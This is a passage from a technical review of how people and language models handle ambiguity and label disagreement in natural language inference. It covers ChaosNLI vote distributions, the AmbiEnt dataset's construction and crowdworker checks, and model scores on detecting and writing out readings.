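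Meissner and colleagues report that the distance fell by about a fifth on both sets. Part of that drop came from more training. Compared with the copy trained on the same pairs with gold labels, the reduction was 18 percent for SNLI and 13 percent for MultiNLI. Accuracy improved only slightly, with about eight more SNLI pairs classified correctly.

They also tried 55,517 slider ratings from UNLI, converting each into a distribution. A rating halfway up the scale became 100 percent neutral, and one three-quarters of the way up became half neutral and half entailment. The results were mixed, and generally improved once they removed the most extreme ratings. Because each UNLI rating is a single number, it also doesn't show whether people disagreed.

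Five rough votes per pair were enough to bring BERT closer to the human distribution on MultiNLI than giving every label equal probability. None of the 2020 models had done this. BERT was still nearly four times as far from the human distribution as the second group of people was.

### Language models and the human votes

General-purpose language models brought no immediate improvement. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023) reports a distance of 0.376 for a version of GPT-3 on the MultiNLI pairs, worse than assigning every label the same probability. Flan-T5-XXL, a model trained on many tasks written as instructions, did better at 0.269.

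*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) later tested six larger models, from the Llama and Mistral families, that had not been tuned for chat. It posed each pair as a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer letter. All six models' probabilities were closer to the human votes than BERT's or equal probabilities for every label, but still much further away than one group of people's votes are from another's. The distance shrank with model size and fell steadily during training, contrary to what Nie and colleagues had found for the 2020 models.

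Madaan and colleagues also examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, had labeled differently from the original gold label. They found some room for interpretation in every one. In one pair, the premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit" and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The model chose neutral, as did 31 of the hundred annotators, while the other 69 chose contradiction. Replacing the original gold labels with the hundred annotators' majority labels raised this model's accuracy on the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI from 64.0 to 69.7 percent.

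A model may do better if it sees why people chose their labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, used 341 MultiNLI pairs for which linguists had provided four explained labels. They asked Mixtral and Llama 3 to label each pair with and without these explained labels, and compared the models' probabilities with the pair's hundred votes in ChaosNLI.

| Source of the distribution (341 pairs) | JSD from the hundred votes |
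|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.307 |
| The linguists' own label shares | 0.282 |
| The original MultiNLI votes | 0.281 |
| Mixtral alone | 0.292 |
| Mixtral with the linguists' labels and explanations | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 alone | 0.245 |
| Llama 3 with the linguists' labels and explanations | 0.232 |

The explanations helped Mixtral much more than Llama 3. With them, both models came closer to the hundred votes than the linguists' label shares did, partly because the linguists' four labels often leave one option with a share of zero, while a model spreads some probability over all three. Chen and colleagues also found that a small distance from the votes did not guarantee useful training data. Model-made distributions with similar distance scores produced quite different results when used to train smaller models.

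Explanations from linguists are expensive, but *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) reports that explanations written by a language model work about as well for this purpose.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs from each part of ChaosNLI. The models matched the hundred-vote majority label on 64 to 72 percent of MultiNLI pairs. The best SNLI score was 84.2 percent, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second group of people in 2020 matched the majority on 86 percent of MultiNLI pairs and 94 percent of SNLI pairs, so these models were still clearly behind. They date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

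Since one model gives one answer, a researcher might hope to imitate a crowd by asking several models and counting their votes. Kohli found that this works poorly because the models make the same mistakes. A standard formula converts k votes with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. It was 0.391 on the MultiNLI pairs, so the votes of nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Ten simulated human votes, drawn from the ChaosNLI distributions, were equivalent to about 5.8 independent votes.

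All nine models missed the majority label on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. In about half of these, they chose contradiction, although it was the correct label for only 16.5 percent of the whole sample. Disagreement among the models tended to rise with disagreement among people, but the correlation was only 0.30.

### Does reasoning help?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This might help them find a second reading, or it might push them toward a single answer. When Kohli prompted the nine models to reason first, the accuracy of their majority vote on MultiNLI fell slightly, from 72.0 to 69.2 percent, and their errors became more alike.

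*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answer probabilities of seven open reasoning models before and after they reasoned. Accuracy rose for all seven on SNLI but fell for five on MultiNLI. In nearly every case, the probabilities moved slightly closer to the human votes.

They then gave each model the reasoning that the other models had written. On MultiNLI, the choice of reasoning text explained 99.5 percent of the variation in accuracy, while the choice of model explained 83 percent of that in distance from the human votes. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning determines which answer a model ranks first but has little influence on how the model divides the remaining probability.

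Their way of calculating probabilities may have contributed to that result. A model produces a raw score for each answer, and the usual conversion, called softmax, turns scores of 20, 25 and 15 into a probability of more than 99 percent for the second answer. Chen and colleagues instead divided each score by the total, which gives 33, 42 and 25 percent. This keeps every distribution fairly flat regardless of the reasoning. They checked the result with a softened version of softmax and got a similar pattern, but that version flattens the probabilities too. Their published distances also appear to omit the square root, so readers can't compare them directly with the other JSD figures.

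Another option is to ask a model directly what share of people would choose each label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers, but not on NLI. Asking directly almost always gave shares closer to the human votes than sampling ten answers from the model did. Tests that use the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters may therefore underestimate how well it can predict disagreement.

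Ni and colleagues also compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with ordinary chat models built on the same base. On items where people strongly disagreed, the reasoning models were closer to the human shares in only 18 percent of 50 matched comparisons. Asking the ordinary models to think step by step improved their estimates in 70 percent of comparisons, so written reasoning is probably not why the reasoning models did worse. They suspect the cause is the training, which rewards reasoning models for reaching a single correct answer in subjects such as mathematics.

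They read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and a chat model gave different estimates. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered how people's backgrounds might differ. This difference between the models may matter less in NLI, where background explains less of the disagreement than it does for hate speech.

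## AmbiEnt: label sets, rewrites and the crowdworker check

A hundred votes on a ChaosNLI pair measure how much people disagree, but not how each person interpreted the sentence. For AmbiEnt, Liu and colleagues had experts write out the readings and label them. Crowdworkers then judged the results for the ambiguous pairs.

### Ambiguity as an effect on the label

Listing every meaning of a sentence is impractical. Liu and colleagues cite a study that counted the possible analyses of sentences in one parsed collection, including every order in which words such as "every" and "some" can apply. Five percent of the sentences had at least 650,000 analyses, though few of the differences between them would matter to a reader.

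Liu and colleagues count a pair as ambiguous only if its plausible readings lead to different labels. Suppose the premise is "We finally reached the bank", which could mean a riverbank or a financial institution. If the hypothesis is "We got to the river", the riverbank reading gives entailment and the other gives neutral, so the label set is {E, N}. If the hypothesis is "We arrived somewhere", both readings give entailment, so the pair counts as unambiguous. This rule keeps the annotators' task manageable, but a model can miss the two senses of "bank" in the second pair and still label it correctly.

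AmbiEnt has 1,645 items, of which about 579 (35.2 percent) have more than one label. The ambiguity is in the premise in 74.3 percent of these items and in the hypothesis in 32.6 percent, including 6.9 percent with ambiguity in both. For each label, these items include a rewrite of the ambiguous sentence that allows only one reading. Almost all the ambiguous sentences (97.5 percent) have exactly two rewrites, and the rewrites are on average only 2.4 words longer than the originals.

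### Building the dataset

Liu and colleagues wrote or picked 142 items by hand, taking some from linguistics textbooks and existing NLI datasets. One textbook item has the premise "John opened the door again" and the hypothesis "John opened the door before". The premise entails the hypothesis if John is repeating his own action. But "again" can mean only that the door had been open earlier, in which case the pair is neutral.

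The other 1,503 items began as machine-written text. Liu and colleagues took a pair that two annotators had labeled differently in WANLI, an earlier NLI dataset. They added the four pairs with the most similar representations in an NLI model, then prompted InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, to write more pairs whose sentences were related in the same way. The five pairs often shared a pattern. In one group, sentences such as "When I was young, I was obsessed with the supernatural" suggested, without stating it, that the speaker no longer was.

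| Stage | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|
| Usable output from 21,273 prompts | 104,071 |
| After removing copies, very short texts and repetitive patterns | 77,564 |
| After a model filter and rough balancing of the labels | 16,826 |
| Annotated by linguistics students | 2,616 |
| Kept by both students | 2,020 |
| Kept by the researchers | 1,503 |

The filter was a RoBERTa model that could assign several labels to a pair. A pair passed if the model assigned at least 5 percent probability to more than one label. Liu and colleagues stopped at 2,616 annotated pairs because expert annotation was slow and had diminishing returns.

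The annotators were 37 linguistics students at the University of Washington. Two students worked separately on each pair and chose every label they found plausible. If a student chose more than one label, they also provided a rewrite for each. Either student could discard a pair that was offensive or badly written. One of the researchers then merged the two annotations and could add a reading that both students had missed.

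AmbiEnt was meant to keep ambiguous pairs, but 43 percent of the annotated pairs dropped out, more than the third that the RTE-1 organisers removed. Much of this was presumably poor machine-written text, but the researchers also removed pairs that depended on vague words or on the order of events. For example, "I didn't realize that I left my keys at home" entails or contradicts "I realized I left my keys at home", depending on which sentence comes first in time. People can disagree about such pairs too, so AmbiEnt covers only some causes of disagreement.

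The hand-picking, the use of disputed pairs as models for new ones and the RoBERTa filter all favoured ambiguity, so the 35.2 percent figure does not show how common ambiguity is in ordinary text. Even with this selection, the experts gave most of the generated pairs a single label. At most 39 percent of those pairs would be ambiguous even if none of the hand-picked ones were.

The experts did not always agree among themselves. Four researchers annotated the same 50 pairs, and Liu and colleagues calculated kappa separately for whether each label belonged in the set. Kappa was 0.65 for entailment, 0.62 for contradiction and only 0.44 for neutral. Neutral may be harder because it often goes with a cautious, literal reading, and the annotator has to decide whether anyone would read the sentence that way. This uncertainty affects exact-match scoring, because one doubtful label can make a whole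 set count as wrong.

### Two items and their rewrites

One AmbiEnt item has the premise "This seminar is full now, but interesting seminars are being offered next quarter too" and the hypothesis "There will be more interesting seminars next quarter". The hypothesis is syntactically ambiguous because "more" can modify either "interesting seminars" or just "interesting". The first reading, rewritten as "more seminars that are interesting", means there will be additional ones, as in the premise, so the label is entailment. The second, rewritten as "seminars that are more interesting", compares next quarter's seminars with this quarter's. The premise makes no such comparison, so the label is neutral.

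In another item, the premise is that many schools have banned a novel because of its explicit language, and the hypothesis is "The novel has not been banned in many schools". The hypothesis is ambiguous because the scope of "not", meaning how much of the sentence it negates, is unclear. One rewrite is "There are many schools where the novel has not been banned". This is neutral, because the premise is compatible with either many or few schools not having banned the book. The other rewrite begins "It is not the case that" and denies that many schools have banned the book, which contradicts the premise.

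Nine crowdworkers labelled the original pairs and then the rewritten ones. The table has two more items. In one, it is March and a couple plan to schedule their wedding for "next December", and the hypothesis is that they plan to schedule it for next year. In the other, John and Anna are married, and the hypothesis is that they are not a couple.

| Ambiguous wording | Votes on the original | Label set | Votes on one rewrite | Votes on the other |
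|---|---|---|---|---|
| "more interesting seminars" | 7 E, 2 N | {E, N} | 9 E | 9 N |
| "not been banned in many schools" | 4 N, 5 C | {N, C} | 9 N | 9 C |
| "next December" | 3 E, 2 N, 4 C | {E, C} | 9 E | 9 C |
| "are married" | 5 N, 4 C | {N, C} | 7 N, 2 E | 9 C |

The votes do not always match the label set, even roughly. Two workers chose neutral for the wedding, although neither reading supports that label. They may have noticed both readings and used neutral to mean "can't tell". In another item, the premise is that a study finds "nearly half" of Americans favour gun control, and the hypothesis changes this to "half". The label set is {E, C}, because "half" can mean about half or exactly half. One worker chose entailment, two chose neutral and six chose contradiction. The 20 percent rule that Jiang and de Marneffe used would turn those votes into {N, C}, although the experts accepted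 entailment but not neutral.

The gun-control item also shows how hard it is to separate ambiguity from vagueness. Liu and colleagues excluded the question of whether a six-foot man is "tall" but kept the question of how exact "half" is.

### What kinds of ambiguity AmbiEnt contains

Two of the researchers sorted a random sample of 100 ambiguous items by type.

| Type | Share | What differs between the readings |
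|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 44.8% | The literal meaning or what the speaker suggests |
| Lexical | 20.0% | The sense of a word |
| Syntactic | 8.6% | The grammatical structure |
| Scopal | 7.6% | How far a word such as "not" or "many" reaches |
| Coreference | 2.9% | What an expression refers to |
| Figurative | 1.9% | A literal or figurative meaning |
| Other | 14.3% | Anything else |

An item could have more than one type, and the percentages are consistent with a total of 105 tags. If that total is right, two tags were figurative and three were coreference, too few to estimate how common either type is in the dataset.

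A large share of the ambiguity in AmbiEnt is pragmatic, which reopens the argument over what counts as an inference. In one such item, the premise is that Carolyn had talked to two senators and the hypothesis is that she had talked to three. The label is contradiction if "two" means exactly two and neutral if it means at least two. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch would have given implicatures a separate label. AmbiEnt keeps the three standard labels and treats the literal and suggested readings as equally correct. Someone who thinks that only literal meaning should count could therefore reject the label for the suggested reading on many of its ambiguous items.

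Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Ambiguity Types for NLP*, proposed eleven finer types. One is ellipsis, where a sentence leaves words out. In "Calvin will honor his father and Otto will too", Otto may honour Calvin's father or his own. The researchers planned to tag AmbiEnt with these types and then build a more balanced dataset with more examples of the rare types.

Liu and colleagues appear to have swapped two labels in one of the original paper's examples. The premise "You should visit Norway in the summer" can refer to the coming summer or to the season in general, and the hypothesis is that summer is a good season to visit. They label the coming-summer reading as entailment and the season reading as neutral. Li and colleagues label the coming-summer reading as neutral, which makes more sense. The label set is the same either way, so a test that scores only the set would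 not reveal the mistake.

### The crowdworker check

Liu and colleagues then tested whether people without expert training would accept the experts' readings. They invited workers who had helped to build WANLI, and 29 of those who passed a short test took part. These workers were not linguists, but they had more practice with NLI than most people. Nine of them reviewed each item, in three steps:

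1. They saw the original pair and chose one label.
2. They saw the ambiguous sentence alone, with three candidate interpretations in random order, and marked each as possible or not. Two candidates were the experts' rewrites. The third was a distractor, which Liu and colleagues made by machine-translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back. (Items with three real readings had no distractor.)
3. They saw the original pair again with each candidate in place of the ambiguous sentence, and labelled all three versions.

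Agreement on the original pairs was very low, with a kappa of 0.12, compared with 0.67 on the rewritten pairs. If the three labels were equally common, two workers chosen at random would agree on about 41 percent of the originals and 78 percent of the rewrites.

Workers accepted the experts' readings 96.7 percent of the time and the distractors 46.7 percent. On average, 93.7 percent of workers accepted all of the experts' readings of an item. On 89.7 percent of items, the majority accepted all the readings and gave each one the experts' label. Liu and colleagues use this last figure as the human baseline for the language models they tested, all of which scored well below it.

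They conclude that individuals can recognise several readings of a sentence, and that much of the apparent disagreement between annotators comes from uncertainty in the text. The change in kappa is good evidence for this because the same people labelled both versions. If they had disagreed only because some were stricter than others, the strict ones should have stayed strict on the rewrites and the disagreement should have remained.

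The result applies to items that experts had already judged ambiguous. The workers did not review the roughly 1,066 items with a single label, so the experiment doesn't show how much disagreement they would have caused, or what share of the disagreement in SNLI or MultiNLI comes from ambiguity. Some disagreement has other causes. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) found that annotators may take the same hypothesis to answer different questions, and *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators sometimes give similar reasons for different labels.

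### Did the workers accept too much?

Some distractors were fair paraphrases, which makes their acceptance rate of 46.7 percent less alarming. For example, the wedding sentence was translated back from Yorùbá as "It is March, and they are to be married in December", and eight of nine workers accepted it. Only one worker accepted the back-translated hypothesis about seminars, "There will be many more exciting conventions in the next half".

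How lenient the workers were depends on how many distractors were faithful. If workers accepted faithful distractors as often as the real readings, a faithful share of about 48 percent would mean they rejected every unfaithful one, while a share of 25 percent would mean they accepted about 30 percent of the unfaithful ones. Liu and colleagues do not report the share. They have released the data and code for the experiment, and AmbiEnt is licensed for free reuse, so another team could have experts count the faithful distractors.

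A garbled back-translation is easy to reject, so a harder test would offer a fluent sentence with a meaning the original cannot have. The real rewrites also tend to change only a few words, while back-translation can reword the whole sentence, so a worker could do fairly well by accepting the candidates that looked most like the original.

Another risk is that a rewrite adds information instead of choosing between meanings. In one AmbiEnt item, the premise is that something is the only way to make the law serve the people instead of the reverse, and the hypothesis is that the law should serve the people. The rewrite for entailment adds "as it should be" to the premise, which is roughly the hypothesis itself. Nearly any neutral pair would become an entailment if an annotator could add the missing fact. Liu and colleagues noticed the same problem in rewrites by language models, and crowdworkers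 marked some of those as correct.

This objection doesn't apply to the seminars and schools items, because their rewrites only make the grammar explicit. For items like these, the check is convincing evidence that the disagreement comes from the sentence, but it is weaker evidence when the rewrite adds a claim.

The order of the steps may have helped too. By the third step, workers had seen the competing readings side by side, which draws attention to how they differ. This could explain why the two workers decided that John and Anna were not a couple once the premise said they were "both married". Giving each rewrite to people who had not seen the other would remove the effect.

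### Recognising a reading and finding one

The crowdworkers only had to recognise readings that someone else had found. Their first votes record which label each person chose, but not whether anyone had noticed a second reading. The researchers could add to the linguistics students' annotations because even the students sometimes missed a reading.

In *The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered*, Poesio and Artstein (2005) asked eighteen students to find ambiguity for themselves. The students read a dialogue about moving railway freight and marked what each phrase referred to, with instructions to mark more than one answer if the reference was ambiguous. In one passage, a boxcar "has a bad wheel" and the speaker says people will start "fixing that at midnight", where "that" could be the wheel or the boxcar.

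In the first half of the dialogue, 15 of the 72 phrases were marked as ambiguous by at least one student, with 55 markings in total. On average, fewer than four of the 18 students marked each of those phrases, so most students gave a single answer even where another student had seen two. In the second half, 8 of the 76 phrases received a total of 21 markings. These counts may be too high, because students sometimes marked several earlier remarks to show that all of them had contributed to a plan.

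Marking references is a different and more tedious task than NLI, so the rates do not apply directly. But they suggest that ordinary annotators asked to list every plausible label would miss many readings they would accept if shown them. A label set like AmbiEnt's therefore needs someone to search for the readings. Comparing the workers' 89.7 percent with the score of a model that has to produce the set unaided also favors the workers, because they had the readings in front of them.

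### Detecting ambiguity before inferring

Jayaweera and Dorr want NLI systems to do this search themselves. They propose four stages: decide whether a pair is ambiguous, classify the type of ambiguity, write out the readings, and infer a label for each. For the schools item, a system would flag the hypothesis as ambiguous, classify the ambiguity as one of scope, produce the two rewrites, and label one neutral and the other contradiction. The user would then see why there are two answers, which a label distribution cannot show.

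The AmbiEnt paper prioritises ambiguity over other causes of disagreement because a system can look for it in the text without knowing anything about the annotators. It argues that clearer instructions can fix gaps in the guidelines, and that differences in annotators' behaviour need checking because some are mistakes.

It is less clear that ambiguity can be judged independently of people. AmbiEnt's experts agreed only moderately on when the neutral label belonged in a label set, and Jayaweera and Dorr use "ambiguity" more broadly. In one of their examples, an organisation hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people when a new building opens, and the hypothesis is that it already has a waiting list. They call this an ambiguous implicature, but no phrase in the premise seems to have two meanings, and readers may differ only in what they are willing to guess.

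The order of the stages is also awkward under AmbiEnt's definition of ambiguity. A pair is ambiguous only if its readings lead to different labels, so a system has to infer a label for each reading before it can determine whether the pair is ambiguous. A detector that used only the premise would flag "bank" even when the hypothesis was "We arrived somewhere". This may be acceptable for a rough first screening, since the last stage would show that both readings had the same label, but the first stage cannot make the final decision.

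Errors also accumulate across stages. Suppose a system detects 80 percent of ambiguous pairs, rewrites 80 percent of those correctly and labels each rewrite correctly 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes every stage correctly for only about 52 percent of two-reading pairs. Detection alone has been hard for language models. *Correct-Detect* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B recognised ambiguity in at most 21 percent of a small set of ambiguous AmbiEnt items.

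Jayaweera and Dorr present no experiments and name the lack of data labelled by type of ambiguity as the main obstacle. They suggest using AmbiEnt's rewrites as clues for adding such labels. AmbiEnt also does not mark which words cause the ambiguity, so *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) uses it only to test whether a method can tell ambiguous pairs from unambiguous ones.

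Choi's study of negation and quantifiers in ChaosNLI is partly a reply, since it tests whether one kind of textual feature can predict disagreement. Using 20 such features, Choi could pick out the more disputed pair about 61 percent of the time when given one pair from the more disputed half of the data and one from the less disputed half, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A detector built on these features would be of little use. But a sentence can contain "not" without being ambiguous, so the result does not rule out detectors that look for competing readings. Hypotheses that combine different kinds of operator, such as "not" and "many" in the schools item, tended to draw more disagreement, though Choi had only 28 of them and drew no firm conclusion.

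Experiments on related tasks disagree about whether it helps to look for ambiguity first. In question answering, *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) reports that checking for ambiguity, then asking the question again with added evidence, gave more accurate answers to underspecified questions. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) studies conversations in which people wrongly believe that they agree. A model first chose the four expressions most likely to have several interpretations, then wrote multiple-choice questions about them to expose the misunderstanding. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this scored 39.9 percent, compared with 43.0 percent for writing questions about the conversation directly. The other models tested also did worse with this method, so some of these misunderstandings probably do not start from an ambiguous phrase.

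## AmbiEnt: what language models scored

Nobody appears to have published AmbiEnt results for the largest language models of 2026. The newest scores come from smaller models and measure only how well a system can tell ambiguous items from clear ones. The best method does this moderately well. Scores on the harder tests, in which a model writes out the readings or gives the whole label set, date from 2023.

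### Telling ambiguous items from clear ones

*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* tested GPT-5.4-mini and two small Gemini models on 150 AmbiEnt items, half of them ambiguous. Each method gave every item an ambiguity score. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random ambiguous item gets a higher score than a random clear one, so guessing would give an AUROC of 50 percent.

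The simplest methods prompt the model for a label several times and treat changes in its answer as a sign of ambiguity. With GPT-5.4-mini, four such methods scored between 57 and 59 percent. They can miss ambiguity in items like the cat pair, because a model that always interprets "I'm afraid" as bad news will answer "contradiction" every time.

The paper's own method, ShaQ, has the model pick out phrases that might be ambiguous and write three possible clarifications of each. The model then labels the pair five times under every combination of clarifications, so an item with two such phrases gets 45 answers. The score is the entropy of all the answers minus the average entropy within each combination. If one clarification of "I'm afraid" always gives neutral and another always gives contradiction, in equal numbers, the score is 1 bit. If the answers vary as much after clarification as before,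 the score is 0.

ShaQ reached an AUROC of 78 percent with GPT-5.4-mini, 76 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Its F1 scores of 74 percent with GPT-5.4-mini and 66 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite look less impressive, because flagging every item as ambiguous gives an F1 of about 67 percent on a balanced set.

Asking a model outright whether a question is ambiguous works badly, and the result depends on the wording. In *Correct-Detect*, GPT-4o detected 21 percent of the 62 ambiguous items when prompted to stop and consider whether it had enough context. When prompted only to answer "Ambiguous" if it found the question ambiguous, it detected none of them, though its accuracy on their 62 unambiguous counterparts rose from 69 to 74 percent.

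The same paper shows why a score for detecting ambiguity means little without the score on clear items. In a separate test on pronouns, GPT-4o with one prompt flagged 99.6 percent of the ambiguous sentences but named the right person in only 5 percent of the clear ones. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, flagged 73 percent and got 42 percent of the clear ones right. People flagged 78 percent of the ambiguous sentences and got 77 percent of the clear ones right.

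*CHAmbi* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduced a Chinese successor to AmbiEnt. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families whether each sentence in that dataset was ambiguous. A third of the sentences were, so always answering "no" would score 66.6 percent, which no model reached. The Gemma models scored 34 to 36 percent, about the same as always answering "yes". The most accurate model, the smallest Qwen 2.5, seems to have answered "no" nearly every time.

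Mo and colleagues report that asking for step-by-step reasoning helped in most cases. When they read the largest Qwen 3 model's reasoning, they found that it commonly missed the ambiguity, attributed it to the wrong part of the sentence, or settled on one reading too early.

Newer models do much better on some related tasks. *Deictic* ambiguity concerns words such as "here" and "you", whose reference depends on the situation. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), GPT-5.2 reached a balanced accuracy of 94 percent. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each of a set of business tasks, and GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 88 to 96 percent of them. But the prompt specified exactly three, so the models did not have to decide whether a text was ambiguous. Current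 models would therefore probably beat the 2023 results on AmbiEnt, but these scores do not show by how much.

### Writing out the readings

Liu and colleagues gave six models released in 2023 or earlier three tests, using only ambiguous items. In the hardest test, the model had to write the rewrites itself. They told it in the prompt that some ambiguity affected whether a claim was correct, so it did not have to work out whether the claim was ambiguous. They also showed it four solved examples and asked for two or three interpretations, each with a verdict of true, false or inconclusive.

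Three crowdworkers then judged the output for 50 random items. As in the crowdworker check, an item passed only if the majority accepted every rewrite and agreed with its label. GPT-4 passed on 16 items, or 32 percent. Because the sample is so small, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 46 percent. ChatGPT came next with 18 percent.

The experts' own rewrites passed on 89.7 percent of items, which is a fair comparison here because the rules were nearly the same.

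Liu and colleagues also scored the rewrites automatically with Edit-F1, which compares the words a model added and deleted with the words the experts added and deleted. If the experts replaced "afraid" with "worried" and the model changed a different word, the model scores zero, however similar the sentences are overall. GPT-4 scored 18.0 percent. The measure is strict, since a good rewrite also scores badly if its wording differs from the experts'.

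The human judgments can be wrong in the other direction. One item has the premise "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" and the hypothesis "He follows his dreams". The premise can mean that he ignores her advice so that he can follow his dreams, or that she advises him to follow his dreams and he ignores her. To resolve the ambiguity, a rewrite has to make clear which is meant, for example by starting "His mother advises him to follow his own dreams".

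ChatGPT repeated the premise and added "and therefore does follow his dreams" for one reading and "and therefore does not follow his dreams" for the other. Each ending fits only one meaning, so both rewrites are technically correct. But ChatGPT could have produced them by adding the hypothesis and its negation to the premise, without detecting that "to follow his own dreams" can attach to either "ignores" or "advice".

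The human scores may therefore overstate how well models can identify the source of an ambiguity, as Liu and colleagues warn. They do not report how often the shortcut succeeded. Asking the model to name the phrase with two meanings would be a simple extra check.

### Judging statements about a reading

In another test, the model received an ambiguous sentence with one of its rewrites and judged four statements about them, such as "This may mean: I'm worried the cat was hit by a car". Because each sentence also has another reading, the four correct answers are the same for every item. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

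| Statement | Correct answer | GPT-4 | FLAN-T5 | LLaMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This may mean … | True | 91.6 | 85.9 | 96.1 |
| This does not necessarily mean … | True | 68.8 | 28.2 | 92.1 |
| This cannot mean … | False | 81.8 | 100.0 | 11.8 |
| This can only mean … | False | 9.9 | 11.6 | 19.9 |
| Average | | 63.0 | 56.4 | 55.0 |

GPT-4 had the highest average of the six models, at 63.0 percent, where chance is 50 percent. But LLaMa scored 55.0 percent by answering "true" to nearly everything. FLAN-T5 mostly accepted the positive statements and rejected the negative ones, as would be expected if it treated the rewrite as the sentence's only meaning.

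GPT-4 judged all four statements correctly for only 2.5 percent of rewrites, while random guessing would get 6.25 percent. The low score is mostly due to the last statement, that the sentence "can only mean" the given reading. For 76 percent of pairs of readings, GPT-4 agreed that the sentence might mean either one, but also that it could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second. People also say "this can only mean" to announce a conclusion, which may have misled the models, but this explains only part of the result. If GPT-4's errors on the four statements were independent, it would have judged all four correctly about 5 percent of the time. The lower figure suggests that when GPT-4 rejected "can only mean", it was often rejecting the reading itself.

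### Predicting what comes next

The remaining test uses the probabilities a language model assigns to possible continuations of a text, without asking the model any questions. If a model allows for both readings of an ambiguous sentence, continuations that fit either reading should be reasonably likely. After "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", for example, these should include both "I'm going out to look for her" and "We buried her this morning".

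Liu and colleagues had each model write 100 one-sentence continuations of every rewrite. They then measured how much less likely these became when the ambiguous sentence replaced the rewrite:

D ≈ (1/100) Σ log [P(c | d) / P(c | a)]

Here c is a continuation, d is the rewrite and a is the ambiguous sentence. D estimates the KL divergence between the model's distributions of continuations for d and a, so a low value means that the model assigns the continuations similar probabilities after either sentence. The researchers also made a false reading by swapping a noun for another of the same category, such as "library" for "school". The model passed an item if the false reading had a higher D than every real one.

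FLAN-T5, the smallest model, scored highest, at 81.0 percent. Random ranking would score 32.8 percent, since a correct answer usually means ranking the false reading last out of three. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could not be tested because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities the test requires.

A model can pass this test without representing two readings. If the false version of the cat sentence is about a dog, its continuations will mention a dog, which is unlikely after a sentence about a cat, however "I'm afraid" is read. When the program found no noun it could swap sensibly and no pronoun to change, it used the word "corgi". Liu and colleagues concede that most of their swaps may have made the test too easy. They also note that the rewrites are often more formal than the originals, which makes the test harder because a formal continuation is less likely after a casual sentence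 even if the meaning fits.

### Why the ranking changes

| Model | Correct readings written | True-or-false accuracy | Continuation ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 0% | 56.4% | 81.0% |
| LLaMa | 10% | 55.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-3 | 2% | 57.8% | 75.7% |
| InstructGPT | 4% | 49.6% | 71.4% |
| ChatGPT | 18% | 57.7% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 63.0% | not tested |

FLAN-T5 wrote no acceptable set of readings but came first on continuations, while LLaMa was the best of the four fully tested models at writing readings and the worst at continuations. The rankings differ partly because each test also requires some other skill. Writing the readings requires fluent editing and following the format of the examples. The true-or-false test depends on handling "necessarily", "cannot" and "only", and the continuation test depends mostly on keeping to the topic. GPT-4 came first in both tests it took,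 which suggests the ranking is not arbitrary, but it did not take the third.

A model may also represent an ambiguity internally without showing it in its answers. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found that models could not reliably identify ambiguous sentences when asked. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, which sometimes identified ambiguity with more than 90 percent accuracy. This is good evidence that the information is present in the model, though a probe may use patterns that the model never uses.

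Some of the failures may have had nothing to do with ambiguity. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, asked GPT-3 and four Llama 2 models for the usual single label on AmbiEnt items. With every reading counted equally, accuracy ranged from 28 to 41 percent. A model that always gives the same label to a two-reading item cannot exceed 50 percent. The experts' rewrites have only one reading each, which removes that limit, but the models still failed at ordinary inference on them, scoring 27 to 40 percent when random guessing gives 33.

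Zhang and Choi had more success with a clarifying question and its answer, both written by GPT-3.5, which was given the readings. These raised the larger Llama 2 chat model's score from 28 to 49 percent, but GPT-3's score barely changed. A question and answer may have been easier for the chat models to use than a subtle change of wording.

### Classifiers that predict a label set

Liu and colleagues also trained smaller RoBERTa-based classifiers to predict an item's label set directly. They tested the classifiers on ambiguous and unambiguous items together and scored them in three ways.

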